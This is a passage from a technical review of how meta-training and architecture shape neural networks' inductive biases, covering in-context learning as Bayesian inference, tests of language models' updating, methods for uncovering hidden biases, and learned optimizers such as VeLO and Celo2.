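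Early in training, $N$ is small, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. The memorizing predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks, so the other term grows with every step and eventually wins. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the step at which this happens:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K(M)}{\gamma\, \Delta L(M)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

A longer list of tasks raises $N^*$ by increasing the complexity gap $\Delta K$ and shrinking the loss gap $\Delta L$. The loss gap shrinks because a long list resembles the distribution it came from. The exponent amplifies both effects. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction would quadruple the time before memorization takes over. With enough tasks, $\Delta L$ is so small that the model would still be generalizing at the end of any practical training run.

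The model fits well. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three parameters in each setting, using only some combinations of task number and training length, and then predicted the transformers' outputs on the rest. They repeated this with different network widths, sequence lengths and task sizes. In linear regression, the model explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in the outputs. But all three settings are small, and two predictors are enough to describe almost everything the networks do in them.

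The two studies disagree about very long training. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers above the threshold kept moving towards ridge regression, even when they trained small ones four times as long. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorization even with many tasks, which they take as a refutation of the earlier result. Their formula could fit that result if the crossover came after those runs ended, but it is harder to reconcile with transformers that kept moving towards ridge regression. Both studies predict that a network with enough varied tasks and an ordinary amount of training will generalize.

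The list of training tasks therefore doesn't determine the prior alone. With 8,192 tasks, the small transformer of Raventós and colleagues was above its threshold and the larger one was below it. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found more memorization in wider networks, and in their model the penalty on complexity shrank as width increased. A larger network or a longer training run can thus turn a soft preference into a hard limit, and because the loss on the training tasks keeps improving, only a test on new tasks would reveal the change.

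Networks near the crossover may also be unable to change how much they rely on each predictor as examples arrive. In the model, their output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, and meta-training fixes the weights. In the example with slopes, equal weights would leave the estimate close to 0.7 however many examples arrived. A Bayesian learner that was unsure which prior was right would instead shift its weight to the generalizing predictor once the examples fitted neither slope on the list. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model to sequences from training tasks, so it remains open whether networks are this rigid on new tasks.

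### Rare tasks and heavy tails

Even when every task has some weight, the shape of the distribution affects how quickly a network learns the unusual ones. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compare distributions with light tails, such as the normal distribution, and heavy tails, which give more weight to tasks far from the centre. For an ideal Bayesian predictor with $n$ examples, they prove that the expected error in identifying the true task $T^*$ is at most about

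$$\frac{c}{n} \log \frac{1}{p(T^*)},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $p(T^*)$ is the prior density at the true task. The logarithm is the same quantity that bounds the total log loss of an ideal forecaster. The table gives its value for a normal distribution and for a heavy-tailed one, Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom, when a task is a single number and both distributions have the same variance.

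| Distance of the task from the centre, in standard deviations | Normal | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

By this bound, a network with the normal prior may need about five times as many examples as one with the heavy-tailed prior to learn a task ten standard deviations out. For a task only two standard deviations out, the normal prior is slightly better.

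However, heavy tails make the prior harder to learn from a limited number of training tasks. A second theorem bounds the gap between a network's loss in training and its loss on new tasks from the same distribution, and the bound is worse for heavier tails. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression to test both predictions. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, light tails worked best on test tasks close to the centre of the training distribution, and heavy tails worked best on distant ones. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails on distant tasks disappeared.

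The number of training tasks also matters more when the observations within a task depend strongly on one another. In an experiment with random processes, cutting the training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for a process with a long memory but barely changed it for one with a short memory. The test tasks were centred on the training distribution, so the network didn't have to extrapolate.

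Azizian and Hasan also show that if the prior has zero density at the true task, the ideal predictor's error need not approach zero as it sees more examples.

### Outside the support

Theoretical results differ sharply depending on which part of a prompt is new to the network. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes an unfamiliar task from an unfamiliar instruction for a familiar task. In one of its examples, a speaker of Indian English writes "revert" to mean "reply", but the model's coding data mostly uses the word to mean "undo". If training never paired "revert" with replying, applying Bayes' rule literally would rule out the intended task, whatever examples followed in the prompt.

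A trained network needn't be so strict. Tong and colleagues assume that it extends its scores smoothly from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones, so an odd word carries a large but finite penalty. Suppose the penalty is 12 units of log evidence and each worked example adds 2 units in favour of replying, the intended task. Replying then leads from the seventh example onwards. Repeating the same odd word in every example doesn't change this, because the repetitions add no new evidence. But if each example comes with a different odd instruction that costs 3 units, replying falls further behind with every example.

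The finite penalty is a property of the network and isn't determined by the training distribution, so the theorem holds only for networks that extend their scores in this way. Tong and colleagues agree that examples cannot select a task with zero prior weight. The network may still be able to carry out such a task as a series of familiar steps, assuming, as they do, that someone supplies the steps. They bound the resulting error by adding up the errors of the steps, so one unreliable step can ruin the result.

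Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic result in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* by changing the inputs while keeping the distribution of regression tasks the same. They analyse a transformer with a single attention layer, which predicts the target for an input by finding earlier examples with the same input. The network is trained on a fixed set of input vectors and tested on different ones. Small changes do little harm, but if the test inputs are at right angles to all the training inputs, the network cannot match them and does no better than random guessing. It can fail this badly even when the test inputs lie in the same space as the training inputs, if they point in unfavourable directions within it.

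In the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, the transformer learned the new tasks, which came with familiar kinds of input. A network thus inherits a way of processing examples as well as a prior over tasks, and that processing can fail even when the task is well within the prior's support.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training text, so nobody can compute its memorizing predictor. Researchers instead test whether the model's forecasts have properties that Bayesian forecasts must have. The tests use *exchangeable* data, whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. A Bayesian forecaster that treats data as exchangeable gives the same forecast whatever the order of the examples. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, conversely, any forecaster that treats a sequence as exchangeable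 behaves as if it had a prior and applied Bayes' rule.

Another requirement is that beliefs should not drift without new evidence. Consider the forecaster with a Beta(1,1) prior after seven heads in ten flips. Its forecast for heads is $8/12$, or about 0.667. Now let it generate an eleventh flip from its own forecast and treat the result as data. With probability $2/3$ the flip is heads and the forecast rises to $9/13$, and with probability $1/3$ it is tails and the forecast falls to $8/13$. The average is

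$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{9}{13} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{8}{13} = \frac{2}{3},$$

exactly where it began. This is the *martingale property*. A forecaster that lacks it can change its mind, on average, by consulting itself.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. They gave each model 50 coin flips and let it continue the sequence. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models drifted. Most models also failed with numbers from a normal distribution, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but acknowledge that long sequences are a harsh test because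 small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of a lapse at each step has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in 100 steps.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *From Drift to Coherence* that the drift can be temporary. They had Llama 3.1 answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of answers with a few sampled independently removed most of the shift, and further training also reduced it. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Their test also measures the model's consistency with itself, which provides little information about how it learns from outside evidence.

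The same idea applies to reasoning. If a forecaster updates only on evidence, its initial belief should not predict which way that belief will change. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's initial belief predicts the change after the model has reasoned or debated with a copy of itself. A model that tends to become surer of its initial belief has entrenched it, even if its reasoning appears to weigh evidence.

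Order matters too. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested began with a bias towards heads. When a prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, models without instruction training largely ignored it and still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent. Actual flips moved the forecasts more. To see how the models weigh old and new flips, the researchers switched from a coin with a 75 per cent chance of heads to one with 25 per cent halfway through a sequence of 100. The forecasts resembled those of a Bayesian who multiplies the counts of heads and tails by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below one before adding each new flip:

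$$a \leftarrow \gamma a + [\text{heads}], \qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + [\text{tails}].$$

The bracket is 1 if the flip has that result and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the total count would settle at the equivalent of ten flips. Such a forecaster soon loses its initial bias and adapts quickly when the coin changes, but its forecasts keep fluctuating no matter how many times a fair coin is flipped.

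Discounting old flips violates exchangeability, but it is sensible if the coin might change. A forecaster whose prior allows for change can fail both the order test and the martingale test while following Bayes' rule perfectly. Most text isn't exchangeable, so a language model may well have acquired such a prior. Failing the tests rules out only Bayesian updating with a prior that treats the data as exchangeable. Wurgaft and colleagues make a similar point about their own networks, arguing that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian.

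Training can remove much of the sensitivity to order. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a transformer trained specifically for Bayesian prediction gave nearly the same forecasts when its examples were shuffled. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Trial order did not affect the models' predictions when people judged which of three objects was the odd one out, a task where order carries no information. It did affect them in an experiment where each trial depended on earlier ones.

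Sensitivity to order may also reduce accuracy only slightly. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) prove that the expected extra log loss from using one arbitrary order equals the loss that would remain after averaging the forecasts over all orders, plus the loss added by not averaging. They measured this total for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, mixing 1 per cent uniform guessing into the forecasts. After 256 random binary symbols, the log loss was 0.020 and 0.011 bits per symbol higher than that of an exact Bayesian calculation. The forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian calculation than to a simple count of past frequencies, especially with few examples.

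Forecasts can be inconsistent even when the average loss is low. By another inequality in the same paper, with a loss of 0.020 bits, the typical difference between forecasts from two different orders can be as large as 17 percentage points. That may hardly matter for predicting a long sequence, but it could matter a great deal for a single decision near a cut-off.

The size of the updates is a separate problem. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models by giving them evidence one piece at a time over a conversation. With coin flips, the smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while the larger models' often moved too far towards 0 or 100. In another task, the models had to identify which of four types a film viewer belonged to, then predict how the viewer would rate another film. Larger models identified the type more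 reliably, but they did not reliably use it to make better predictions.

The models also treated the same evidence differently depending on the form of the conversation. Samanta and colleagues had them judge personal conflicts described by one of the people involved. The models favoured that person more when they talked with them than when they only read the account.

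## How much does the architecture decide, and how can a hidden bias be measured?

How a language model updates depends on both its training text and its architecture. Separating their effects requires repeating the training many times, which is possible with small networks but not with language models. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) meta-trained 430 models of four architectures on the same tasks to find out how much the architecture matters.

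### Four architectures on the same tasks

The four architectures were multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. The multilayer perceptron is the simplest. It connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and has no built-in assumption about how its inputs are arranged. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image, which suits patterns that mean the same thing wherever they appear. LSTMs are recurrent networks that learn what to keep in memory.

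Bencomo and colleagues tuned the starting weights $\phi$, as in MAML, along with a separate step size for every weight. The inner loop was a single step. For comparison, they trained the same architectures from random starting weights on each task for up to 200 steps with AdamW, a standard hand-written optimizer.

In one family of tasks, the networks had to learn a rule about 16 objects that differed in colour, shape, size and pattern. Each input was either a picture of an object or a string of four bits describing it. With five labelled examples, randomly initialized networks reached 64 to 73 per cent accuracy after 200 steps, depending on the architecture and input format. Meta-trained networks reached 82 to 86 per cent after one step. With 15 examples, meta-training cut the gap between the best and worst combinations of architecture and input format from five percentage points to one.

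The second family used modular arithmetic. In each task, the network had to learn the remainder when a number from 0 to 99 is divided by a hidden modulus $m$. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on odd moduli up to 39 and tested on even ones up to 40. With 20 noisy examples, the randomly initialized networks had mean squared errors between 5 and 35 on the even moduli after ten steps, and then began to overfit. The meta-trained networks had errors between 0.9 and 2.5. Some differences between architectures remained, but they were much smaller than without meta-training.

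Very different architectures can therefore acquire much the same bias, so it is risky to blame an architecture for a failure. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that convolutional networks can learn to judge whether two shapes are the same or different if they start from meta-trained weights. Earlier work had suggested that they lack the bias needed for this task.

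### How starting weights hold a bias

A short calculation shows why starting weights matter so much. Let each row of a matrix $H$ hold a network's internal features for one example, so that the entries of $K = HH^\top$ measure how similar the network's starting weights make each pair of examples. If the output layer starts at zero, the outputs after one gradient step of size $\eta$ are

$$F_1 = -\eta\, K G,$$

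where $G$ holds the gradient of the loss with respect to each output. The label of one example thus changes the prediction for another in proportion to their similarity in $K$. Before any learning takes place, the starting weights have already determined which examples count as evidence about which others.

Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026), in *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, used this idea to move part of one architecture's bias into another. They took a deep network with random weights and adjusted a shallower one until both treated the same inputs as similar. Then they discarded the deep network and trained the shallow one normally. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, was up to about four percentage points higher than with ordinary initialization and the same training budget. Accuracy also improved when they used random noise instead of images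 for the adjustment, so the benefit did not come from extra exposure to photographs. Some of the advantage of depth therefore comes from the similarities that a deep network starts with, although a gain of four points leaves much of the advantage to be explained by depth itself.

Meta-training also seems to organize the updates made from the initial weights. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, meta-trained transformers on sequences that alternate between two numbers, such as 5, 42, 5, 42. Five updates from random weights, on 100 sequences each, gave an average match of 0.06 with the intended sequences (on a scale from 0 to 1), while a single update from meta-trained weights gave 1.00.

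They then did arithmetic on the trained weights. Write $\theta_{[1,5]}$ for the weights after one update on sequences that alternate between 1 and 5. The combination

$$\theta_{[1,5]} + \theta_{[2,6]} - \theta_{[2,5]}$$

gave a network that alternated between 1 and 6, although it had never trained on that pair. Over 100 such combinations, the average match was again 1.00. Changing the second number apparently moves the weights in the same direction whatever the first number is, so the network can learn the two separately. Mixing weights from different meta-trained starts gave a match of about zero, which means that each start has its own arrangement. Tenenbaum and McCoy have not yet shown that the arrangement causes the fast learning.

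Networks with the same architecture and meta-training can also differ in their internal arrangements. Tenenbaum and McCoy meta-trained ten LSTMs on sequences made of two segments of varying length. In three of them, the arithmetic worked with the first segment and the total length as the separate parts. In five, it worked with the two segments as the parts, and in two it worked with neither pair.

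*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that training may preserve, distort or erase the preference for simple solutions that a network gets from its starting weights. But a rule designed to learn in one step leaves little time to erase that preference.

### When a learned bias is worse than none

Bencomo and colleagues also used another split of the moduli, with 1 to 20 for meta-training and 21 to 40 for testing. The table gives mean squared errors with 100 examples. The multilayer perceptron, LSTM and transformer received numbers as bitstrings, and the convolutional network received them as images.

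| Network | Meta-trained, moduli 1–20 | Meta-trained, moduli 21–40 | Random start, ten steps, moduli 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.099 | 52.4 | 25.1 |
| Convolutional | 0.127 | 55.0 | 29.2 |
| LSTM | 0.018 | 112.8 | 21.8 |
| Transformer | 0.200 | 77.7 | 38.2 |

Every meta-trained model had an error above 50 on the new moduli, whatever the input format or number of examples, and did worse than the same architecture trained for ten steps from random weights. The LSTM was the most accurate on familiar moduli and the least accurate on new ones. A randomly initialized LSTM had an error of only 37.6 after a single step, so the extra steps don't explain the meta-trained LSTM's failure.

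The LSTM also had enough information, because the 100 examples covered every whole number from 0 to 99 and so included a noisy version of every answer. Adding examples increased its error, from 99.4 with 20 examples to 112.8 with 100.

The plotted predictions suggest why. Bencomo and colleagues show that an LSTM, in this case trained on images, predicts curves resembling those of the training moduli even when the examples clearly support a different function. Suppose the true modulus is 30 and the network predicts as if it were 15. Both functions are sawtooths, but the network's drops to zero twice as often. Its answers are right for the first half of each true cycle and 15 too low for the second half. The mean squared error is about 101, compared with about 77 for always guessing the average value. A network with random weights has no bias toward short cycles, so even a few steps bring it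 closer to the data.

Guessing the mean would score about 78, averaged over moduli 21 to 40. The meta-trained LSTMs did worse than this with both input formats. Perceptrons and convolutional networks did better, so they still had some useful information about the new functions despite their learned bias. Because the meta-trained networks took only one step, the experiment doesn't show whether more training would have overcome their bias.

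When earlier tasks make a learner worse at a new one than it would have been without them, researchers call it *negative transfer*. Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, trace it to the use of one shared prior for all tasks. A learner with such a prior cannot tell which of its training tasks resemble the new one, so the prior may push it in the wrong direction. In their alternative, the prior for task $t$ is centred on

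$$\phi + W z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is a short list of numbers describing the task's causal mechanism and $W$ is a learned matrix. For a new task, an expert compares its mechanism with those of the training tasks, and the method infers $z_t$ from these comparisons. A doctor could say, for example, that type 1 and type 2 diabetes have similar symptoms but different causes. This reduced negative transfer in simulations and in predictions for unfamiliar diseases, but the learner now depends on the expert's judgement and on whether similar mechanisms really call for similar weights.

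In a small reinforcement learning study, *Quasi-Monte Carlo Initialization for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Soltes (2026) selected starting weights using three simulated movement tasks. The selected weights did somewhat better than a standard start on similar tasks, though only one of the three selection methods gave a statistically significant gain. All three did clearly worse than the standard start on dissimilar tasks. The inner loop can also do harm on familiar tasks. *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) describes agents whose starting policy already did well on some tasks but got worse at them after the update.

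Ordinary pretraining can also cause negative transfer. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares ways of preparing a network to infer a reward function from demonstrations. On every task, the network performed worse after ordinary pretraining than when trained from scratch. Meta-training the starting weights improved performance, even when the test images contained unfamiliar objects. A mismatch between the old tasks and the new one seems to cause the harm, and meta-training can reduce or worsen it depending on which tasks it covers.

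### Where the architecture still helps

In the third experiment of Bencomo and colleagues, networks received five examples each of 20 handwritten characters and had to classify new examples of the same characters. The researchers meta-trained the networks on 30 alphabets or on a subset, such as ancient or Asian alphabets only, and tested them on 20 other alphabets. Random guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time.

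| Network | Random start, 200 steps | All alphabets | Ancient only | Asian only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% | 14.6% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% | 61.4% |

Without meta-training, the transformer was more than 60 points behind the convolutional network. With meta-training on all the alphabets, it nearly caught up. The LSTM stayed far behind, so even on fairly familiar tasks meta-training does not always make up for the architecture. When meta-training covered only ancient alphabets, the convolutional network lost 5 points and the transformer lost 34. The transformer had to learn how images work from the alphabets, whereas the convolutional network's filters already handled a stroke the same way in every position.

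The number of alphabets alone doesn't explain these losses, since training on a few European alphabets gave almost the same accuracy as training on all the alphabets. But that result may be unreliable, because for both the perceptron and the transformer, the reported accuracies for European, Middle Eastern and all alphabets agree to three decimal places, which would be a surprising coincidence.

An architecture's bias applies to every task, including those absent from meta-training. Meta-training on a wider range of tasks can also prepare a learned optimizer for unfamiliar ones, but only the architecture can help with tasks that nobody noticed were missing.

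### Searching for functions that a learner finds easy

Bencomo and colleagues could recognize the LSTM's bias because they knew its training moduli and could plot its predictions as a curve. For most learners, nobody knows what bias to look for. *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits* (Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham, 2023) presents a method that needs no prior guess about the bias. The researchers train a second network to find functions that the learner generalizes accurately from a few examples, reasoning that the learner is biased towards these functions.

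This second network, with weights $\psi$, gives each input $x_i$ a label $z_i = f_\psi(x_i)$. The learner under study trains on about 30 of these labelled inputs and then predicts labels $\hat{z}_i$ for others. The labelling network adjusts its weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \sum_i (z_i - \hat{z}_i)^2 + D(z),$$

and the learner starts afresh for the next round. The first term is the learner's error on the inputs it did not train on. To reduce it, the method follows the gradient back through the learner's whole training run. This is meta-training in reverse, since the outer loop changes the task and leaves the update rule alone.

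Without the second term, the search would soon find a trivial answer, a function that gives every input the same label. Almost all learners generalize perfectly on such a function, so it doesn't help distinguish them. $D(z)$ measures how far the labels are from an even spread between $-1$ and $1$, so constant functions are heavily penalized. Requiring the labels to have a fixed variance also works.

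Dorrell and colleagues first tested the method on learners whose bias can be calculated mathematically. For ridge regression, the search found a linear function, as expected. For a network that trains only its last layer, theory predicts a preference for the smoothest patterns, and the function the search found matched the predicted family almost perfectly. To find more than one function, they added a penalty for overlap with those already found. They can also compare two learners by searching for functions that one generalizes much better than the other.

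Dorrell and colleagues then applied the method to a model of the circuit that fruit flies use to learn which smells are good or bad. In real flies, cells in the middle layer tend to connect to inputs from the same group. In the model, this wiring made the circuit extend what it learned about one input to the rest of the group, but only when they also required the connections to be excitatory. Every input in a group then pushed the same middle cells in the same direction.

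The method produces a function that someone still has to interpret, which is easy for a curve but hard for a function of thousands of pixels. In a test on handwritten zeros and ones, the labelling network separated the two digits with 99 per cent consistency, but the researchers could recognize this only because they already knew the classes. A second limit is that a list of easy functions fully describes the bias only for linear learners and their close relatives, because how easily other learners learn two functions separately does not determine how easily they learn the sum.

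With only about 30 examples per round, the search cannot distinguish a soft preference from a hard limit. The result also depends on the inputs the researcher supplies. Dorrell and colleagues did not try the method on a meta-trained rule. For the LSTM trained on small moduli, the search would probably find functions with short cycles, but it would not show what the LSTM does with longer cycles.

A related method doesn't need correct test labels. In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) train two networks on the same labelled images from different random starts, then measure how often they agree on new images. Agreement is high for labels that people chose and close to chance for random ones. The researchers search for labellings that produce high agreement, and exclude trivial ones by requiring the labellings in a set to differ from one another. One of the labellings seems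 to depend on the image background. They also use such labellings to split an ordinary dataset so that a shortcut works in the training part but not in the test part, and networks trained on this split fail on the test part. Agreement is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient, since two networks with the same bias can agree on a wrong answer.

Researchers can also start from the task and look for the bias that suits it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) does this by meta-training the activation function, the curve each unit applies to its input.

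### Testing for a suspected bias

If researchers already have a hypothesis about the bias, they can test it directly, and the answer is easier to interpret. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, look for a hidden penalty $R$ that training behaves as if it were adding to the loss. If each step follows the gradient of $L + R$, then

$$\nabla R(\theta_t) = -\frac{\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t}{\eta} - \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

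Everything on the right can be measured. The researcher proposes a form for $R$, such as $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, and estimates $\lambda$ from the differences. For linear models whose training was stopped early, the method recovered the penalty that theory predicts. It was less successful with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A penalty on squared weights explained little of the difference, a sign that the hypothesis was incomplete, and training with that penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce the original networks' performance.

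Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test a model's bias by training it further on many small artificial datasets and studying how it extrapolates. They first trained a transformer to predict planets' positions in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly. If it had acquired a bias towards Newton's mechanics, it should have learned quantities such as force from few examples. But its force predictions were poor. The formulas that best described them differed between five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law.

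Another test used models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. A model with a bias towards the true state of the game should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and usually different answers for different boards. Training the transformer on Othello left its score for treating identical boards alike at about 0.70, where 1 is perfect, but lowered its score for telling different boards apart from 0.84 to 0.62. It became more likely to treat different boards as the same, especially boards that allow the same next moves. Predicting legal moves doesn't require telling such boards apart, and the models still tended to treat them alike in new tasks where the whole board mattered.

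Architecture mattered here too. On a simpler problem, tracking a position on a line with five places, an LSTM and a transformer both learned to predict legal moves perfectly, but the LSTM scored 0.78 for giving the same answer in the same state, while the transformer scored 0.48.

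## How far do learned optimizers work beyond the tasks they were trained on?

A learned optimizer can train networks far larger than any in its meta-training, and for much longer runs. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) meta-trained VeLO on a huge variety of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) used only four tiny image tasks and 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train Celo2. Celo2 works better on large networks, but it has a narrower job than VeLO and requires more tuning by hand.

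### From gradient to weight change

Adam, the most common hand-written optimizer, keeps two exponential moving averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by a step size. AdamW adds weight decay.

Celo2 replaces Adam's formula with a small network. The inputs for one weight include its current value, its gradient and three fading averages of the gradient, which cover roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. Others describe the size of recent gradients, both for that weight and for its row and column in the weight matrix. Celo2 divides each input by its typical size across the matrix. A network with two hidden layers of eight units then turns the inputs into a single number $u_i$, and the weight changes by

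$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{u_i}{\mathrm{rms}(u)} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_i.$$

Here $\mathrm{rms}(u)$ is the root mean square of the outputs across the matrix, so the typical change is $\eta$ whatever the raw outputs were. The user chooses the step size $\eta$ and the weight decay $\lambda$. For weight matrices, the full version of Celo2 also *orthogonalizes* the outputs before this division, which makes the update about equally strong in every direction. Moudgil and colleagues took this step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer.

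Celo2 applies the same small network to every weight, so it can run on a target network of any size, but it may not train a large one well.

### Why short training runs mislead

For a learned optimizer, the inner loop is a training run, called an *unroll*, and the score is usually the run's average or final loss. Calculating a gradient back through thousands of steps tends to give noisy or exploding values. Recent work mostly uses evolution strategies instead, which make small random changes to the optimizer's weights, measure the effect on the target network's loss, and move the weights towards the changes that lowered it.

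Basic evolution strategies need complete training runs for every meta-training step. Celo2 uses a version that takes less compute because it updates the learned optimizer after every 50 steps of an ongoing run. This version records the earlier random changes to the optimizer so that it can account for their delayed effects.

Long unrolls take a lot of computation, which is a reason to use short ones. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) show in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that short unrolls favour small step sizes, which bring quick early gains but poor results later.

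A small example shows why. Suppose a network has two weights and the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.001)\,\theta_2^2.$$

The loss is steep in $\theta_1$ and nearly flat in $\theta_2$. Each weight starts far enough from zero to contribute 0.5 to the loss. At every step, noise in the data moves the apparent minimum for $\theta_1$ by a random amount with variance 1. The table gives the expected loss for two step sizes.

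| Step size | After 100 steps | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

The larger step keeps $\theta_1$ jittering around its minimum, which raises the loss from the start. The smaller step reduces the jitter but hardly moves $\theta_2$. Meta-training with 100-step unrolls would therefore produce a step size of 0.05, although 0.5 is better in the long run. The best plan is to use 0.5 for the first 4,900 steps and 0.05 for the last 100, which brings the loss down to about 0.017.

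Wu and colleagues prove that the conflict between short-term and long-term progress disappears if there is no noise or if the loss is equally steep in every direction, but neural networks usually have both noise and uneven steepness. When they meta-trained step sizes on standard image datasets with 100-step unrolls, the resulting step sizes were too small by several orders of magnitude. This bias comes from the length of the unrolls, so more varied tasks would not remove it. It does no harm in few-shot learning, where the real task is also short.

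### VeLO and the regularities its tasks shared

Metz and colleagues avoided short-horizon bias by completing each training run and scoring only the final training loss. They generated tasks at random by combining datasets, loss functions and network designs, including transformers, image networks and other learned optimizers. The runs lasted up to 20,000 steps at first and up to 200,000 later.

For each weight matrix, VeLO runs an LSTM that receives summary statistics, the current training loss and the fraction of the run completed, and generates the weights of a tiny network that computes the change to each weight. VeLO therefore sets its own step sizes, and the user only has to state the length of the run in advance. During meta-training, it learned a schedule that raises the step size at the start and lowers it towards the end. Within one task, step sizes for different matrices can differ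 by a factor of a million. The loss sometimes stalls or even rises during a run, then drops sharply just before the stated end.

On 83 small tasks similar to those in meta-training, a single run of VeLO beat every hand-designed optimizer that had only its step size tuned. On more than 85 per cent of the tasks, it also beat a variant of Adam with the best of 1,000 settings. But *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation on four larger workloads, found no consistent advantage in speed or quality of the result. It also found that the run length given to VeLO needs tuning for each problem.

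Metz and colleagues also report where VeLO fails, and the failures match regularities in its meta-training. Few of the training tasks had as many as 25 million weights, and VeLO fell behind on networks with more than about 500 million. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer. Run length had a similar effect. On a network that predicts the properties of crystals, VeLO was far better than a tuned baseline for runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but in runs of 200,000 steps or more, its results got worse in absolute terms.

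Every meta-training run had also started from random weights. When the researchers applied VeLO to a network that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss immediately spiked. This matters because people often fine-tune trained networks on new data. The meta-training tasks also included no reinforcement learning. VeLO trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with one reinforcement learning method, though less well than Adam did, but with another method the robot only learned to stand still.

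Training on thousands of architectures and datasets did not prevent these failures, because nearly all the tasks still had small networks, limited run lengths and random starting weights.

### What Celo2 won and what it matched

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 with unrolls of up to 2,000 steps on four tasks, in which small networks classify digits, clothes, objects and house numbers in images of 8 by 8 pixels. They then tested the optimizer on three much harder kinds of task.

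The largest model tested was a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times the size of the meta-training tasks. Moudgil and colleagues trained it on half the usual amount of text for a model of its size. Training with Celo2 stayed stable, and they report that Celo2 outperformed both VeLO and tuned AdamW, though elsewhere they call it only "competitive".

The second test was to train a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest unroll. Celo2 clearly beat both optimizers and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. VeLO's meta-training had included ImageNet data and vision transformers, while Celo2's had included neither. On three Atari games, Celo2 did far better than VeLO but only matched tuned AdamW.

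Moudgil and colleagues tuned Celo2's step size for each problem, and on the language models they tried seven step sizes and three levels of weight decay. In the language and ImageNet runs, a hand-written schedule raised the step size at the start and then lowered it. Plain Adam trained some parts of the language models, such as the embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers. They tuned AdamW at least as much as Celo2 but did not tune VeLO.

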